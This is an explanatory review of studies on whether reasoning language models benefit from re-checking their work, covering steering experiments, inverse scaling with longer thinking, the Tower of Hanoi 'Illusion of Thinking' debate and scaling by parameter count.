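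Many repairs could go uncounted, because the models spent most of their tokens before the first candidate answer. On harder problems the first candidate came later, which left even more room for uncounted repairs. Some of the 3.75 points credited to better first answers may therefore come from better correction before those answers. Training on more re-checks did not lengthen the part before the first answer, which is evidence against a large increase in early repairs, but a larger share of those repairs may have succeeded.

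The study thus supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. Once these models have written a complete answer to a mathematics problem, they rarely replace it with a better one.

### Suppressing re-checks in small and large models

Another way to measure the value of re-checks is to prevent them, wherever they occur in the chain. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, split chains of thought into steps at the blank lines and labelled a step as a re-check if it contained "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". They then calculated the difference between the model's average internal state at the start of a re-check and at the start of any other step. Adding a multiple of this difference, d, to the internal state z changes how often the model re-checks:

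new state = z + λ · d

A negative λ suppresses re-checks and a positive one encourages them. Yan and colleagues made the change only at the start of each step, because changing every token damaged the reasoning.

They compared three sizes of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions in the same way. The results on GSM8K with strong suppression (λ = −0.96) were:

| Parameters | Steps with a re-check, normally | Accuracy, normal → suppressed | Loss | Tokens saved |
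|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 23.4% | 85.90% → 84.33% | 1.57 points | 60.5% |
| 7 billion | 23.0% | 92.90% → 92.01% | 0.89 points | 46.9% |
| 14 billion | 19.6% | 95.15% → 95.07% | 0.08 points | 43.2% |

The larger models re-checked almost as often, but re-checking helped them less, and Yan and colleagues conclude that re-checks become more redundant as models grow. However, the comparison of all three sizes covers only GSM8K, which is easy for a 14-billion-parameter model, so it cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of easy problems. On the harder MATH-500, the same suppression of re-checks lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 91.4% to 89.2%, or about a quarter more wrong answers.

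Re-checks helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama most on problems it could solve but did not solve reliably. Suppressing re-checks lowered its MATH-500 score by 6.8 points on problems it normally solved 50% to 80% of the time, by 3.2 points on those it solved more than 80% of the time, and by 0.2 points on those it usually failed.

The suppression was also imprecise. The four keywords missed 41% of the re-checks identified by another language model. In the two smaller Qwen models, suppression removed 75% to 85% of the tokens in re-checks but also 34% to 44% of the other tokens, so part of the lost accuracy may come from shorter reasoning in general.

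The storage argument could explain why the largest model lost so little on GSM8K, since a re-check would have added nothing if the model had retrieved its answers. But it would also have lost little if it had made fewer reasoning mistakes. Yan and colleagues found that re-checks are more than a verbal habit, because the Llama model's next-token predictions were less certain in the steps just before a re-check than in those before other steps. This also supports the earlier caution about R1-Zero, since answers with more re-checks may be the ones that were already going badly.

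### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

A model that keeps re-checking may abandon a correct answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* describes tasks designed to provoke this. In one, the user has an apple and an orange, and a friend says there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel. The model is asked how many fruits the user has. The answer is two, and the percentage is irrelevant.

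With little or no thinking, the models answered nearly every question correctly. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90%. Its chains of thought show it first trying to use the probability, then considering the simple answer, which was correct, and finally going back to the probability. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable on this task.

Sometimes a longer chain of thought gave a model room to pattern-match by applying a remembered solution. Other counting questions were disguised as famous paradoxes. In one, the model is told the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and must say how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 recognised the birthday paradox and began to calculate, and their accuracy fell as they thought for longer. Adding irrelevant sentences tended to improve the scores, most of all for o3, apparently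 because the paradox became harder to recognise.

In a third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the real grades. Claude Opus 4's predictions correlated with hours of study at 0.43 when it did no thinking, but only 0.22 with the longest thinking setting, as the model gave more weight to sleep and stress. The problem largely disappeared when the prompt included real examples of students and their grades.

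The researchers varied thinking time in two ways. In the first, they asked the model for a certain amount of thinking. In the second, they let the model decide, drew five answers per question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method showed some of the sharpest declines. With five irrelevant sentences in the counting task, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shorter and longer answers. But a model may write more because it is already failing to solve the problem, so the extra length may not cause the failure. On logic puzzles with many clues, accuracy fell consistently with length only when the models chose the length themselves. With the first method, which gives better evidence, the decline was weaker and differed between models.

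Longer thinking did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K. The models also date from 2025, and nearly all the 2026 models that Avena and colleagues tested did better with a chain of thought. These results don't show the effect of parameter count, because each comparison uses shorter and longer answers from the same model.

### Finding the earliest mistake

The theoretical analysis *When Does In-Context Search Help?* offers an explanation of why some re-checks help much more than others. It treats a solution as a path of n steps. If a model picks the right step with probability p each time, a complete attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ, which is about 1% when p = 0.8 and n = 20.

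After a failed attempt, the model marks one step as wrong, which makes it less likely to take that step again:

new score of a step = original score − η · (number of times marked)

The scores are logarithms of relative likelihoods, and η sets how strongly marks affect them. If η is 1, three marks reduce a step's relative likelihood to e⁻³ times its original value, or about 5%.

The benefit depends on which step the model marks as wrong. Suppose each of the 20 steps has two options, giving 2²⁰, or about a million, possible paths. Rejecting only the last step of a failed attempt rules out one path, while recognising that the first step was wrong rules out about half a million. If a model finds the earliest mistake often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps and options. If it looks for mistakes only in the second half of a solution, its chance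 of getting the first step right does not improve during the first 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts.

Approving a step is riskier than rejecting one, because approving a wrong step and making that step more likely lowers the chance of a correct solution. Most of the re-checks that Kang and colleagues counted confirmed the existing answer. This is harmless if the answer is right, but it can make a wrong answer harder to correct.

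The proof assumes that the model can find the earliest mistake with some reliability after encountering it several times, and that it never resumes from a step it has rejected. The researchers tested the first assumption by asking a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find a planted error in arithmetic and equations. The model often picked the right step but sometimes picked a later one. The second assumption fails more seriously, because current reasoning models can repeatedly return to steps they have already rejected. The researchers attribute many failed solutions to this looping.

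They also ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2025 problems and estimated its chance of success from successive points in its reasoning. In the successful solutions, most self-corrections changed this chance only slightly and some lowered it, but a few raised it a lot. The small average gain in *First Try Matters* could hide a similar pattern. The theory contains no term for model size. Larger models would gain more from re-checking if they were better at finding the earliest mistake, but the researchers tested that skill at only one size.

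## Puzzles that are made harder step by step

A longer solution gives a model more chances to make mistakes, which it then has to find. Researchers can study this with puzzles that have the same rules at every size. A model that has learned the rules should be able to solve larger versions, whereas a memorised solution fits only one size. However, low accuracy on large puzzles can mean either that a model doesn't know the right rule or that it knows the rule but makes mistakes when applying it hundreds of times.

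The best-known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, sits on one of three pegs, and the player has to move it to another peg. Only the top disk of a stack can move, and no disk may go on top of a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then the largest disk, and then the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

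M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, and so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Nine disks take 511 moves, so ten take 511 + 1 + 511 = 1,023, which is 2¹⁰ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the rule stays the same.

### Apple's four puzzles

At Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles:

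- *Checker Jumping.* Red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. With n of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- *River Crossing.* Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- *Blocks World.* Stacks of blocks have to end up in a given arrangement, and only the top block of a stack can move.

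The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models were ahead. On the largest, every model scored zero. The reasoning models began to fail on the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves respectively.

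The number of thinking tokens rose with puzzle size at first, then began to fall near the point where accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly far below their token limits. The fall was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini. On small puzzles, Claude's chains of thought often contained the right solution early, followed by wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles the right solution appeared late, and on the largest it did not appear at all.

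Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same sizes. Performance depended heavily on the puzzle. Claude could list about 100 correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but it went wrong after about four moves of a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training, which would suggest that they relied on memory, but the researchers had no access to the training data. They conclude that current models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

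### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three people cannot bring six or more pairs across under these rules, yet the models got a zero for failing to do it. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those puzzles but maintain that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved.

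Lawsen also objected that large Hanoi solutions are too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take 40,950 tokens and 13 take 81,910, which is over the token limit, so Shojaee and colleagues dropped all sizes above 12. But eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen now argues that models understand the pattern and choose to stop early.

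Stopping early does not explain many of the failures. It would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves, whereas the models in Apple's tests made illegal moves. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. In a few trials, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models can state the rule, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so they may have remembered the program.

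### How small slips can look like a collapse

Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of a perfect solution is

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1)

which is 97% for five disks, 77% for eight, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse, although the model is equally reliable at every move.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. The models had to list the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose disks had labels in random order, so a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed as the required number of moves grew, and the accuracy curve matched a formula for small random errors that add up.

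Unlucky sampling of tokens is not the main source of these errors. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token, it failed the eight-disk puzzle, which it had solved 18.2% of the time with ordinary sampling. But a model can still make mistakes when it always picks the most likely token, so this result does not rule out a constant error rate. They also found that Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten, which is harder to reconcile with a constant error rate. Nor does a constant rate explain why the models thought less about larger puzzles.

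### Later tests of the same puzzles

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) reran the Tower of Hanoi with six models. They used other language models to search each chain of thought for remarks that the answer would be too long to write out, a pattern they call "context anxiety".

| | 7 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks | 12 disks | Failures with such remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
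| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 41% | 8% | 0% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 55% | 16% | 2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 29% | 5% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 22% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 66% | 34% | 7% | 0% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 83% | 61% | 22% | 4% | 20% |

Lawsen's explanation therefore fits most failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the two main models in Apple's study, but not most failures of the other four. o4-mini's accuracy fell less steeply than a constant error rate would predict. If 61% of its eight-disk solutions were right, independent errors would leave 14% right with ten disks, but it scored 22%.

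These figures are approximate, since a score of 41% is impossible with the 30 problems per size that the paper reports. The remarks about length were sometimes correct. The researchers estimate that a Claude model uses about 25 tokens per move, so a 12-disk solution would need over 102,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000.

A training experiment suggests that giving up was not the main obstacle, at least for a small model. Igbinedion and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on correct solutions that contained no remarks about length. On seven-disk puzzles, the rate of such remarks fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only two of 30 problems, up from one.

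Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the problem of length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks, where it also used fewer tokens per request. However, one wrong answer was enough to spoil a whole solution, so a small chance of error on each request could still add up.

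The results for River Crossing were very different, and they show that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini had little trouble with three pairs, where the models Apple tested had failed. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These take 197 crossings but are easy, because two pairs can cross each time and one pair can bring the boat back, without separating an actor from their agent. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few solutions.

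The drop in thinking tokens also appears in a task with a one-word answer, so the length of the output cannot explain it. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a set of rules for building strings of symbols and asked whether the rules could produce a particular string. As the strings got longer, the right method needed far more steps, but the number of tokens peaked at around 10% of the limit and then fell. In the GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning was visible, the fall began at about the point where they stopped applying the rules and started guessing. Petty and colleagues infer that o3 and o4-mini did the same, because the token counts of these models followed a similar curve. All these models date from 2025.

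Two of Apple's findings have held up. Models without tools fail on large Hanoi puzzles, and they often think less as a problem becomes too hard for them. The failure Apple found on River Crossing did not recur with Gemini. None of these reruns compared models with and without thinking, so they do not test the claim that thinking is useless on the smallest puzzles. The idea of a fundamental barrier to reasoning has held up least well, because small slips and early stopping account for many of the failures.

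Newer models still have difficulty with very long chains of steps. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models, Sol and Opus, each solved 3 of 100 problems at a depth of 127 without tools. Writing and running code largely solved the problem, and in one comparison accuracy was 88% with code and 1% without. Shojaee and colleagues object that a tool can supply the right answer without improving the model's own reasoning. But writing, running and revising a program also gives a model a way to find its mistakes.

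### Success by puzzle size and model size

The Hanoi tests compare different companies' products, so they are weak evidence about the effect of parameter count. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Laber, Shafi and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made this family by training Qwen and Llama models on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

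The models had to add up a list of numbers, check whether brackets were properly nested, tell whether a string contained an even number of ones, or find the number at a given position in a list. The lists and strings had between 2 and 500 elements, and there were 100 random problems for each task and length. No model could have memorised the answers. The probability of success at length n followed an exponential curve:

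p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate at a hypothetical length of zero, and p∞ is the rate that remains on very long problems, for example from guessing. The decay scale ν measures how slowly success declines. For addition, it rose from 26.4 in the smallest model to 363.5 in the largest. If p₀ is 1 and p∞ is 0, to keep the calculation simple, these values give:

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
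|---|---|---|
| Success with 10 numbers | 68% | 97% |
| Success with 100 numbers | 2% | 76% |
| Success with 300 numbers | Almost zero | 44% |
| Length at which success falls to 50% | 18 numbers | 252 numbers |

A constant error rate would produce this kind of curve. In the simplified version, each extra number reduces the smallest model's remaining chance of success by 3.7% and the largest model's by 0.27%. Both models seem to have a rule for adding that works at any length, and the larger one applies it far more reliably. The curve does not show whether the larger model made fewer mistakes or corrected more of them.

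The decay scale grew as a power of the parameter count N:

ν ∝ N^0.69

The estimated exponent is 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85). Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies ν by 2^0.69, or about 1.6, and a model needs about 2.7 times as many parameters to handle problems twice as long. The exponent was also between zero and one on the other three tasks, so larger models did better but with diminishing returns.

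Larger models did not clearly need fewer tokens to reach a correct answer. When the task was to find a number in a list, doubling the list's length made correct answers 43% to 48% longer at every model size. Larger models used slightly fewer tokens on one task and slightly more on another. Since each token takes more computation in a larger model, a correct answer usually does too.

This is one of the cleaner comparisons by size, because all five models learned from the same reasoning model. But the largest is a Llama model and the other four are Qwen models, and the two families differ in their earlier training and how they split text into tokens. Laber and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the exponent holds for other families or tasks.

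### What the larger model does better

In *Where Larger Models Excel* (June 2026), Lin and Huang looked for differences in the reasoning itself. They compared smaller and larger versions of two reasoning models on questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. Qwen3 scored 59.4% with 8 billion parameters and 65.8% with 32 billion. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored 59.5% with 20 billion and 66.9% with 120 billion.

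The researchers ran every question ten times and kept those that the larger model got right at least 60 percentage points more often than the smaller one, which left 115 questions for Qwen3 and 106 for gpt-oss. Gemini 3 Pro then compared correct solutions by the larger model with wrong ones by the smaller model and described what the larger model had done better. A program sorted the descriptions into groups.

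The most common theme was the use of constraints. The larger models more often worked out which conditions an answer had to meet, then used them to rule out possibilities and check intermediate steps. The smaller models relied more on trial and error. In programming questions, the larger models also kept better track of how variables changed.

Checking steps against known conditions is close to reflection, but the evidence for it is weak. The prompt identified the right solution and asked Gemini to explain why it had succeeded, so Gemini was likely to find good qualities in it. Lin and Huang also left out questions on which the smaller model did better. Gemini might have praised the smaller model's right solutions in the same way.

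### Can more thinking replace more parameters?

Earlier research had suggested that a model can sometimes gain more from extra computation while answering than from extra parameters. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) investigated how far extra computation can substitute for extra parameters. The machine-learning conference ICML lists a 2026 version titled *Think Deep, Think Fast*.

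The researchers gave Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and no reasoning training, up to 256 attempts at each problem and took the majority answer. They also tried more elaborate methods, such as having the model criticise and revise its answers. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.3 did not match the 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason, even with more than ten times the computation. The researchers call this plateau, which is an upper limit on the model's performance, the "reasoning floor".

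Majority voting has a limit that helps explain the plateau. If a model gives the right answer in 20% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

The two Llama models are the same size, so the gap between them comes from training. The result shows that extra attempts could not replace reasoning training, but not whether they can replace parameters. Testing that would require giving a small and a large model the same training and letting the small one use more computation. The experiment also left out trained checking programs, which might pick out a right answer that most attempts miss.

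Thinking tokens did matter for the reasoning models, since cutting their chains of thought short lowered their accuracy towards that of the ordinary models. When the chains were not cut short, however, shorter answers to the same question were more often right, and wrong answers contained more words such as "wait" and "however" for their length. This fits the earlier evidence that models re-check more when a solution is already going badly.

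### What a new proof shows

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine contrasted Apple's findings with reasoning models' achievements in mathematics. The models had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in one shot.

A model that solves an open problem cannot have memorised the solution, because nobody had written one. It may have recognised that a familiar technique would work, as mathematicians also do. But every step of a proof has to hold for the new problem, and resemblance to earlier proofs cannot guarantee that. Such a proof is therefore strong evidence against the claim that language models can only match patterns, though the same model might still answer an altered riddle with the remembered answer to the original.

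A model can succeed at research mathematics and still fail at the Tower of Hanoi. A proof can be hard because nobody knows which idea will work, while a ten-disk solution is hard because it requires 1,023 correct moves in a row. A finished proof also leaves out the model's abandoned attempts, so it does not show how many mistakes the model made and corrected.

The proof also does not show how much the number of parameters contributed, because a new commercial model differs from its predecessors in more than size. One solved problem also gives no success rate to compare with another model's. To isolate the effect of parameters, researchers would have to give the same open problems many times to models that differ only in size. The models that Laber and colleagues tested come closer to this, but the largest has 70 billion parameters, and the task, adding up a list of numbers, is far simpler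 than research mathematics.
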